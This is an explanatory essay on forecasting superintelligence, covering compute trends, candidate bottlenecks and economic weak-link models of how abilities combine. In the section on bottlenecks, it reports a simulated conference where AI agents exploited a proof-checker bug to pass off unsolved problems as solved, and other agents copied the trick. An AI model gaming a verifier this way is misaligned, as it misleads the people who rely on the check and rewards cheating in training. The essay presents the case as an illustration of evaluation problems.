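# Forecasting superintelligence when the bottleneck is uncertain

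## What a forecast of superintelligence has to predict

Superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that clearly outperforms the best human experts, or large organisations of people, at most cognitive work. Nobody has built such a system. Forecasters estimate when someone might, using expert surveys, prediction markets and models that extend trends in computing power. Many forecasts depend on a claim about what AI still lacks, such as enough data, sound reasoning or lasting memory. An input or ability whose shortage limits what the whole system can do is called a bottleneck. The binding bottleneck is the one that limits progress now, so relieving it helps much more than relieving any other.

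### Where authors draw the lines

Most forecasts include an intermediate stage called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Authors define the threshold differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets it at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first system to reach the median on the tasks where AI is weakest would be superhuman at many others.

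*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, instead uses an economic test, the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also shows how much forecasts depend on wording. In one large survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

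*A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into distinct abilities, which together give a score from 0% to 100%. One of those abilities is long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new information, so a system with a poor memory falls short of AGI however well it does elsewhere. The same system would pass RAND's test if it got the work done some other way. Whether a weakness such as poor memory rules a system out therefore depends partly on the definition.

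Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that works perhaps ten times faster. The experts can use only the technology of 2010, because with newer tools they could first build a superintelligence and then give it the problem. The system must also be general, so AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, does not qualify because it only plays Go. A collective of millions of copies of one general model could qualify.

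### How a model gets its abilities

Developers build today's leading systems in stages. In pretraining, a large neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and other data. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system learns by trial and is rewarded for good outcomes. These stages all require compute, meaning processing power and the hardware that supplies it. Genewein and colleagues write that over the last year the later stages have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute use.

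After training, developers usually freeze the network's internal settings. The model can still use new information, but only what fits into its context window, the amount of text or other input it can take into account at once. Software can fetch documents or old notes and place them in the window without changing the network.

### How fast the inputs grow

A forecast has to answer two questions, which Genewein and colleagues put roughly as how much compute there will be at a given time and what abilities it will produce. They consider the growth of compute easier to forecast because it has been fairly steady for a decade or longer. Three trends drive this growth.

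Hardware makers have raised the computing power that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over the last decade, investors have increased spending on AI hardware by about 2.5 times a year. Meanwhile researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Matching AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, takes fewer arithmetic operations each year, by a factor of about three. A gain of this kind in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as a bigger stock of chips, so the rates multiply:

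1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year and call the quantity effective compute. If the trend holds to the end of the decade, effective compute will be about a thousand times today's. Over ten years it would grow by a factor of ten billion.

The margin of error is wide, though, because multiplying the rates also multiplies their errors. A more recent estimate, which Genewein and colleagues also cite, puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. With that figure, effective compute grows 22.5 times a year, which over three years makes more than 11,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold. If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still give 4.5 times a year, using the earlier estimate for algorithms.

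Even at the cautious end of this range, where cost falls fourfold each year, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This calculation applies only to work that AI can already do at some price. Superintelligence requires abilities that no budget can buy today, so a forecaster also needs to know what new abilities more compute will bring.

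### What the inputs buy

Ability is hard to forecast because, unlike compute, it has no countable units. Suppose compute grows tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds one equal step of ability, ability grows in a straight line and progress looks slow. If ability instead rises in proportion to compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, using formulas fitted to past models. They have predicted well over limited ranges but have broken down in some settings.

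Scaling laws usually predict a model's average error, not which skills it will have. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well its models predict unseen data, in this case OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, the model's average surprise at the next token, and lower is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, this is equivalent to guessing among 2.7 equally likely continuations at every step. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, which means working through a problem in written steps. At about 0.76, or 2.1 continuations, a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

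Even a forecaster who had seen the whole curve in 2022 would not have known which abilities would appear at 0.76, because nothing in the numbers identified those thresholds beforehand. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point about the past: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The AI blogger thezvi collected his reaction in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

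The record has a second awkward feature. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, and thezvi notes that their scores barely differ, although the later model could do far more. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from post-training and from the move to models that reason at length before they answer, and log-perplexity does not register this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points the same way: of four measures of ability, three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models drove it. A new method, in other words, changed how much ability a unit of compute bought while forecasters were still fitting curves to the old rate. (There is some doubt about OpenAI's curve itself. Toby Ord worries that its shape is a measurement artefact, and the company concedes that it tested on a small amount of data. Thezvi doubts that this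 explains the shape.)

AI's ability also feeds back into the inputs. Algorithmic efficiency comes from research, and AI now does part of that research. If this feedback becomes strong enough, the growth rate will rise as the systems improve, and an assumption of constant tenfold growth a year will be too low. The feedback might equally die out. There is no earlier case from which to estimate the odds.

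### Seven candidate bottlenecks

More compute helps only until something else runs short. Genewein and colleagues describe seven things that might slow or stop the passage from AGI to superintelligence, and they do not regard the list as complete:

- Models grow faster than the supply of new, high-quality data from which they can learn (the "data wall").
- Investment, chip production, energy and other natural resources may not expand quickly enough to sustain the scaling.
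- Large pretrained neural networks may prove insufficient for AGI, even with RL, tools and longer reasoning added.
- Research may get harder as the field matures, so that each advance costs more effort than the last.
- Systems that learn mainly from human concepts may lack the ability to form new ones from raw data (the "abstraction barrier").
- Nobody knows how to score general ability quickly and reliably above the human level, and without good scores the improvement process may stall or degenerate (the "evaluation problem").
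- Accidents, misuse or public backlash may lead governments or companies to slow development on purpose.

Continual learning, the ability to keep and build on what a system learns after training, has no entry of its own. The paper treats it as an open problem within the current approach to neural networks, where many researchers are working on it.

The evaluation problem is perhaps the least intuitive entry, and the paper illustrates it with an experiment. At a simulated mathematics conference, AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures, and an automatic proof checker judged their work. One agent found a bug that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and used it on problems they had not solved. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats. Training on the checker's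 verdicts would have rewarded cheating.

For each entry, Genewein and colleagues ask whether it is a friction, which slows progress, or a fundamental limit (a blocker), which causes a plateau of several years or more until someone finds a way around it. If a friction cut the growth of effective compute from tenfold to fourfold a year, a thousandfold increase would take about five years instead of three, and a forecaster could still estimate its date. With a blocker, there is no growth rate to extrapolate, so the length of the delay is unknown.

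The authors say nobody can yet draw this distinction with confidence for any of the seven obstacles, because each faces counterforces that may grow faster than it does. For example, research is getting harder. Keeping up Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. But if AI systems could do the researchers' work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many of them in about fifteen months, for the same total cost. The authors concede that part of the tenfold growth comes from extra spending, and that with flat spending the wait would be nearly two years. On these grounds they lean towards calling the rising difficulty of research "perhaps only a minor friction". The argument covers thinking but not experiments, which still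 have to run. It also assumes that AI becomes a competent researcher before progress stalls, which is much of what a forecaster wants to know.

Competition works against a deliberate slowdown, and the two are already in conflict. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary global slowdown in developing frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump did not.

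An obstacle may also block one route to superintelligence but leave another open. If the abstraction barrier holds, it could cap any single system near the human level. Genewein and colleagues think a very large, well-organised group of such systems might still reach superintelligence, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

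AI in late 2026 is very strong but very uneven. Models have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. They have also helped port a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But Genewein and colleagues still see clear practical limitations in continual learning, tasks with very long contexts and robust planning.

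The most familiar attempt to put all this on one scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the estimates of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, from about 30 seconds of programming work for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set. The tasks are also neat and easy to check, unlike many real jobs. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that real research work is far messier, that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in it, and that the gap between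 this and the forecasts is widening.

A forecast has to identify which shortage, if any, now limits the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation inside the company, gives reason to think there may be none. In the passages reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that scores for Anthropic's models have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The uncertainty is wide, and its 95% range runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times. Faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration, most of which METR attributes to the use of AI in research. METR's staff saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would become a significant bottleneck within the next 12 months.

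They were not confident of this. Their picture of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they got more detailed information, and outsiders cannot check their reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to him, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

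## How one weak ability limits a whole system

An AI that does nine parts of a researcher's job very well and the tenth badly could be almost as useful as a complete researcher, or almost useless. Calling the tenth part a bottleneck assumes something about how abilities combine. Economists and computer engineers have expressed such assumptions as formulas, so readers can see what each one implies and where it might be wrong.

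### Three ways to combine abilities

Suppose a system has ten equally important abilities, scored so that a 2 means twice the performance of a 1. Nine abilities score 10, and one scores 1.

Suppose a system scores 10 on nine abilities and 1 on a tenth. The simplest rule for combining the scores is the average, which gives (9 × 10 + 1) / 10 = 9.1. The weak ability lowers the score by less than a point because strength in any ability makes up for weakness in another. The harshest rule is the minimum. If the abilities work like links in a chain, the system performs only as well as its weakest ability, so it scores 1 despite the nine 10s.

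Economists cover the ground between these extremes with the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r)

Y is the performance of the whole system, xᵢ is the level of ability i, and the weight aᵢ is how much that ability matters for the job. The weights sum to 1, and Σ means the sum over all the abilities. The exponent r sets how well one ability can replace another. At r = 1 the formula is a weighted average and the abilities are perfect substitutes. As r falls, low scores pull Y down further, and as r approaches minus infinity, Y approaches the lowest ability level. When r is negative the abilities are complements, meaning each is of little use without the others. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead of r. It measures how readily a producer can swap one input for another, and it is below 1 for complements.

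With r = −1, the example gives 1 / (0.9/10 + 0.1/1) = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The table also includes a more negative value of r, which two economists use for the whole economy, and shows the effects of two improvements.

| Rule | Score | If the weak ability doubles | If the nine strong abilities double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (r = 1) | 9.1 | 9.2 | 18.1 |
| Constant elasticity, r = −1 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
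| Constant elasticity, r = −2.3 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the score is the average, the weak ability isn't worth improving. At r = −1, doubling it raises the score more than doubling the other nine together, so it is the binding bottleneck. Even if the strong abilities were infinitely good, the score would only reach 10.

*A Definition of AGI* scores models by averaging ten abilities with equal weights, but Adam Khoja, one of its co-authors, and the writer Laura Hiscott later described the capability of the full system as "arguably only as strong as its weakest link" (Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). The two rules give very different results for GPT-5, which averaged 57% but got zero for long-term memory storage. Its overall score would be zero under the minimum rule, and also under the constant-elasticity formula with any negative r.

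### Amdahl's law

The best-known bottleneck calculation comes from computer design. In the 1960s some engineers wanted to build faster machines by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, objected that some steps in a program have to run one after another, and extra processors do nothing for those. The law that now carries his name is

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

where s is the share of the original running time that stays at the old speed, p is the rest, and N is the factor by which the rest gets faster. Take a ten-hour job and speed up nine of the hours a hundredfold. Those nine hours shrink to about five and a half minutes, but the tenth hour still takes an hour, so the whole job runs about 9.2 times faster. With a millionfold speedup it would run just under ten times faster, and it can never do better than ten.

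Amdahl's law is the r = −1 case of the constant-elasticity formula, with speeds as the abilities and shares of time as the weights. The ten-ability example could also describe a job in which nine tenths of the work goes ten times faster, and the overall speedup would also be 5.3.

Amdahl's evidence was that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for housekeeping, such as managing data. That share had barely changed in ten years, and he thought designers might halve it but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

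The calculation assumes that the job stays the same size and that nobody speeds up the slow part. Amdahl doubted the second assumption. He remarked that it is always hard to foresee how designers will overcome the current bottlenecks in a single computer, because the easy ones are already gone, but that designers had kept overcoming them. AI forecasters face the same selection effect. The weaknesses left in today's systems have resisted earlier attempts to fix them, so they look permanent whether or not they are.

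### The O-ring and weak-link models

The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the launch temperature. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies this idea to production, which it models as a series of tasks in which any mistake can ruin the product. Each task has a quality q between 0 and 1, roughly the chance that the worker gets it right, and the product's expected value depends on all the qualities multiplied together.

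When the success rates of separate tasks multiply, small differences in each become large differences in the result. Ten tasks at 95% give a 60% chance of a sound product, and ten at 99% give 90%. If nine tasks are at 99% and the last is at 50%, the chance falls to 46%. Unlike under the minimum rule, improving the strong tasks still helps, and it also makes improving the weak one more valuable. Raising the weak task from 50% to 60% adds about nine percentage points when the other nine are at 99%, but only about one when they are at 80%. If AI abilities combine like this, the benefit of fixing a remaining weakness grows as everything else improves, and so does the incentive to work on it.

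Kremer assumes that every task is essential, that different workers' mistakes are independent, and that a firm cannot make up for low-skilled workers by hiring more of them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the multiplication rule to automation and adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating the others, so AI's effect depends on the structure of the bottlenecks, and the number of tasks it can do is a poor guide.

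*Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Charles Jones, 2010) replaced Kremer's all-or-nothing chain with the constant-elasticity formula, which made the strength of the weak link a number that could be estimated. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the formula to study how AI will affect economic growth. It sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which corresponds to an r of about −2.3.

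Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and even infinite productivity in it would raise total output by less than 1%. Half of all paid work makes up about a third of the economy. If machines did that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by only 18%, because the remaining two thirds would limit it. If people kept doing 5% of tasks permanently, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

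These figures depend heavily on the elasticity. If it were 0.75, automating the same third of the economy would multiply output by 3.4 instead of raising it by 18%. Jones and Tonetti argue for a low value because studies mostly put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and in theory that is an upper bound on the elasticity they need. They also point out that the share of US income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0% even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect of an input that is useful only alongside others. But this evidence is about the economy, not about how abilities combine inside one AI system, so a forecaster who uses 0.3 for that purpose is guessing.

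*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that even if regulation or a preference for human-made goods kept large parts of the economy from being automated, the temporary gains before the economy reached the resulting ceiling would be massive. A forecast of when AI will pass a given level may therefore depend more on progress before the ceiling than on the ceiling itself.

### When one ability stands in for another

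AI developers can compensate for a model's poor memory much as people do with notebooks. In what Khoja and Hiscott call a "capability contortion", a model that cannot store new memories keeps a long record of recent work in its context window and rereads it. If strong abilities can compensate for weak ones in this way, r is higher than a list of separate abilities suggests. Jones made a related point about economies in 2010, writing that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than expected because they must be weighed against the possibilities for substitution.

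Weak-link theorists reply that the substitution takes place within a task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but different tasks are complements. Farmers have tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, then with a satellite-guided tractor, but they have always had to till it. On this view, a long context window is a new procedure for the old task of remembering, and a system can remember only as well as its best available procedure allows. Khoja and Hiscott think this procedure breaks down over weeks or months. If so, it would remove the bottleneck for an afternoon's work but not for a year-long project.

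Firms can also rearrange the work around a weakness. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in an unbroken chain. The cheapest arrangement sometimes gives AI a step that a person would do better, because that step sits in the middle of a chain. AI can therefore take over a stretch of work without matching people at every step. Every step is still indispensable in this model, as under the minimum rule, so rearranging the work can change who does the weakest step and what it costs, but cannot remove it.

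### When many systems work together

Genewein and colleagues suggest that a group of AI systems can get past a limit that holds for each member. That depends on whether quantity can make up for quality, and economic models disagree about this. The usual model of research adds everyone's effort into one total. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this implies some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible. Kremer likewise doubted that two mediocre copywriters, chefs or quarterbacks could replace one good one. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* allows for both jobs where quantity can replace quality and jobs where it can't. In what he calls the foolproof sector, two mediocre workers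 supply as much effective labour as one excellent worker.

The two kinds often differ in whether someone can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Ten steps at 95% each gave a 60% chance of success. If the whole chain is run three times and the runs fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If a checker can pick out the good run, the group performs at the level of its best attempt. This is the opposite of the weakest-link rule, and the constant-elasticity formula reaches it as r goes to plus infinity. Mathematical proof comes close to this case, because software can check a finished proof and the number of earlier failed attempts doesn't matter.

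Repeated attempts stop helping if all the copies fail on the same problems, as copies of one model may well do. They also stop helping if the checker is unreliable. In Genewein and colleagues' simulated conference, agents exploited a bug in the proof checker. And no number of attempts will help with a step that no member of the group can do.

A group can divide the work as well as repeat it. Kremer describes a version of his model in which workers notice mistakes and abandon flawed pieces early. In Rembrandt's workshop, for example, one assistant would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. The most skilled workers end up at the last stages, where a mistake destroys the most value. Many ordinary AI systems could likewise do the early stages for a few excellent ones, though the excellent ones would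 then limit how fast the group worked.

Coordination also reduces the gain from adding processors. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only 1.8 times the performance. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his law to people who work with AI agents. The agents divide the routine parts of a project among themselves, but one person has to think through the new parts one at a time. The new share of the project is then s, and if it is a tenth, no number of agents can make the project more than ten times faster.

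### Bottlenecks depend on the goal and the route

In the constant-elasticity formula, the weights depend on the goal. Manual dexterity has zero weight when the goal is proving theorems, so clumsiness does not lower a system's score. If the weak ability in the ten-ability example counted for 1% of the job instead of 10%, the score at r = −1 would be 9.2 instead of 5.3.

Amdahl's limit need not hold when the goal is to do more work, not to finish a fixed job sooner. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported on three physics simulations at Sandia National Laboratories that ran on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, which by Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to about 200. Gustafson's team measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by making the simulations larger as they added processors. He argued that scientists with a bigger computer usually run a more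 detailed simulation in the same time, and that the sequential part hardly grows. If a machine spends a tenth of its time on sequential work and the rest running a hundred processors in parallel, it does about 90 times as much work as a single processor could in the same time. For a job of fixed size that is one-tenth sequential, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 9.2.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* accepts a narrower form of Gustafson's point. Extra agents can solve more routine problems in the same time, but they do not solve a single novel problem faster. Forecasts of the total amount of competent work AI can do should therefore lean towards Gustafson, and forecasts of a particular hard discovery should lean towards Amdahl.

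An ability that is indispensable on one route from AGI to superintelligence may be unimportant on another. Genewein and colleagues distinguish four routes: larger versions of current systems, a new technical approach, large groups of AI systems, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's, and automating them gives a company an edge over competitors. If they are right, AI could do AI research while still lacking many human abilities, and that research might then produce the missing abilities.

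On the weak-link view, AI research is itself a chain of tasks, so the tasks that are hard to automate limit its progress. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix algebra. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions on the route they describe. They cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which automation outpaces such bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough, but they acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation.

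In Tadepalli's model, AI can do some share of research tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. If AI could do 90% of the tasks and had unlimited compute, and the same researchers all worked on the remaining tenth, research output could rise to about 370 times its level without AI. It could not go higher until AI learned more tasks. AI also has to get more work out of each unit of compute, because otherwise a fixed stock of chips is spread more thinly as AI takes on more tasks. These two kinds of progress are complements, so the slower one limits how fast research can grow.

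Tadepalli then simulated the model many times with values drawn from recent data. In 49% of the runs, better software alone made progress accelerate rapidly (a software intelligence explosion), even though people always kept some of the tasks. In 80% of the runs, the amount of work AI gets from its compute grew more slowly than the range of tasks AI could do. The 49% estimate may be too high because it leaves out the compute that AI researchers need for experiments. The result still counts against the idea that a single task AI cannot do must stop AI research from accelerating.

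Jones and Tonetti are more pessimistic partly because they study economic growth rather than superintelligence. Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Each of these could hold back growth for a long time without delaying superintelligence.

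## How doubt about the bottleneck spreads out the predicted date

A forecaster who has decided which abilities superintelligence needs still has to turn that list into a date. This takes only ordinary probability, but the results often surprise people. An example with a few invented numbers shows why.

### The same odds, combined differently

Suppose AI lacks three abilities, superintelligence needs all of them (the weakest-link case), and separate teams work on them at the same time. Superintelligence then arrives when the last of the three does. If each ability has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the three are independent (progress on one is no evidence about the others), the chance of having all of them by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

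If superintelligence requires three abilities, each with a median arrival date around 2030, the median date for having all three is later. If the abilities arrive independently, the chance of having all three reaches 50% only when the chance of having each one reaches about 79%. If each ability has a median wait of four years from the end of 2026, and the same chance of arriving in any year until it does, the median wait for all three is about nine years. That moves the date to around the start of 2036.

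At the other extreme, if the three abilities always arrive together, the chance is 50%. The true chance is probably in between, because some factors, such as the supply of chips and the share of research that AI does itself, speed up or delay every ability at once. Suppose AI research is equally likely to go fast or slowly over the next few years. In the fast case each ability has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030, and in the slow case 20%. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all three is (0.8³ + 0.2³) / 2, or 26%.

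The calculation changes if superintelligence can come by more than one route. With two independent routes, each 50% likely to succeed by 2030, the chance that both fail is 25%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. If a shared cause makes the routes tend to fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is lower.

| Invented case, each item 50% likely by 2030 | Independent | Shared fast or slow pace | Always together |
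|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence needs all three abilities | 12.5% | 26% | 50% |
| Either of two routes is enough | 75% | 66% | 50% |

Two forecasters could therefore agree about every single item and still publish 12.5% and 75%.

### Merge bias

Project planners call the lateness of the last piece merge bias, and it appears wherever several parallel jobs must finish before the next one can start. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, warns that the last path of work to reach such a point sets its date, and that any of the paths may turn out to be the last. GAO's *Path Convergence* adds that the chance of starting the next job on time falls quickly towards zero as the number of jobs before it grows.

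*Project schedule risk analysis*, from the Project Management Institute, gives the example of a project with three identical paths to completion, each with the same uncertainty. The usual calculation adds up the planned days along the longest path and gives 17 days, the same as if there were only one path. According to the article, PERT, a well-known planning method that does allow for uncertain durations, also underestimates the risk when there are several paths, though it works for a single path.

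The bias is easy to calculate for exponential waits, in which the chance of finishing next month stays the same however long the work has already taken. Suppose two teams work independently, each with an exponential wait that averages five years. Because either team could finish first, the first result comes twice as fast, after 2.5 years on average. The other team's remaining wait still averages five years, because the time it has already spent doesn't change its chance of finishing next month. Both teams are therefore done after an average of 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 years, which is 2.5 years longer than either team's own average.

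Requiring a third ability raises the average to about 9.2 years, and requiring ten raises it to 14.6. If either of two abilities were enough, the average would be 2.5 years, because only the first result would matter. If both were needed and researchers could start on the second only after finishing the first, the average would be ten years.

### A date that neither theory predicts

These examples assume that the forecaster knows the binding bottleneck. Suppose instead that she thinks it is either memory, which researchers would fix in about two years, or research judgement, which would take them about twelve. If she gives the two theories equal weight, her average is seven years, a date that both theories rule out. A plan built around that date would be about five years late if the bottleneck is memory and about five years early if it is research judgement.

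Suppose one theory predicts that superintelligence will arrive in years one to three, and the other predicts years eleven to thirteen. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.6 years within each theory and about five years for the two combined. Nearly all of the forecaster's uncertainty comes from not knowing which theory is right. Studying the pace of memory research more closely would hardly reduce it, while good evidence about which bottleneck is binding would remove most of it.

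The median is even less stable than the average. It is 2.8 years with 55% probability on the short theory and 11.2 years with 45%, so a shift of ten percentage points moves the published date by more than eight years.

Something like this seems to have happened to Abram Demski. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a debate with Tsvi, who also writes about the risks of advanced AI, Demski said his views depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median date for superintelligence was decades away after a conversation with Tsvi, but less than ten years away after one with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects it soon.

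Forecasts across the wider field also swung in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recalls that Rob Wiblin, the organisation's podcast host, recorded a video on why many experts' dates had moved later over the previous year. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back towards earlier dates. Some of that swing followed real news, including models that could finish a full day's programming work, so unstable medians explain at most part of it.

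The predicted date also moves later as time passes without superintelligence. If it has not arrived after three years, the two-year theory is ruled out, and the forecaster's average moves from the end of 2033 to the end of 2038.

### Why missing ideas are harder to date than engineering

Theories about the bottleneck also differ in how precise a date they allow. *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) separates "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to their announced dates. Moore's law is the paper's extreme example of predictable grind, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a steady curve.

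Suppose a project has 100 steps in a row, each lasting a month on average with a standard deviation of a month. If the delays are independent, many of them cancel out, and the total averages 100 months with a standard deviation of only ten. The project will very probably take between seven and ten years. If it instead depends on a single idea, with an exponentially distributed wait that also averages 100 months, the equivalent range is about five months to 25 years.

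To show how hard it is to predict when an insight will come, Armstrong and Sotala used two famous open problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the P versus NP question. They guessed from the age of the Riemann hypothesis that a proof was probably not close, but they thought any such forecast would need much larger error bars than a forecast of grind. Mathematicians seldom predict when a proof will be found, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. If AI needs new ideas, forecasting is harder still because forecasters don't know what those ideas are.

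None of this makes a forecast based on grind more likely to be right. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such a forecast only if the forecaster has shown that no new idea is needed, and they found that forecasters often skip this step. The uncertainty would shrink if several different insights could each lead to AI, as with two independent routes, but they say a forecaster would need good reason to assume this.

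Cheap AI labour may allow many repeated attempts to replace some kinds of insight. In April 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that models were very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and that their successes were scattered among many unreported failures. The failures matter little if someone can check the results, as with repeated attempts by a group of AI systems. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and a forecaster can extrapolate the number of attempts.

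By the autumn AI was settling much harder problems than the easy ones Tao described, but this kind of search still needs a clearly stated problem. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI-safety group Redwood Research, covers very large software jobs that are easy to check and puts those that require few new ideas in a separate category. If AI lacks an idea that nobody has yet put into words, no list of problems will include it.

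### The blocker that nobody has listed

A forecaster can allow for an obstacle without being able to name it. Suppose she thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by some date if she has listed everything important, and only a 10% chance if there is a further blocker. She puts the chance of such a blocker at 30%. Her forecast is then

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

For every 10 percentage points a forecaster adds to the chance of a hidden blocker, the forecast falls by 5 points. Two people who agree about data, memory and reasoning can therefore give forecasts anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how likely they think it is that they have overlooked a blocker.

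That was roughly the disagreement between Tsvi and Demski. Demski began with at least a 50% chance that AI that improves itself without limit would arrive by about 2030. Tsvi gave less than a 4% chance that the current work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by 2030. He said he would still have disputed a forecast of 15%, but would have found it less strange. With the invented numbers above, a forecaster has to be 90% sure that a hidden blocker exists to get down to 15%.

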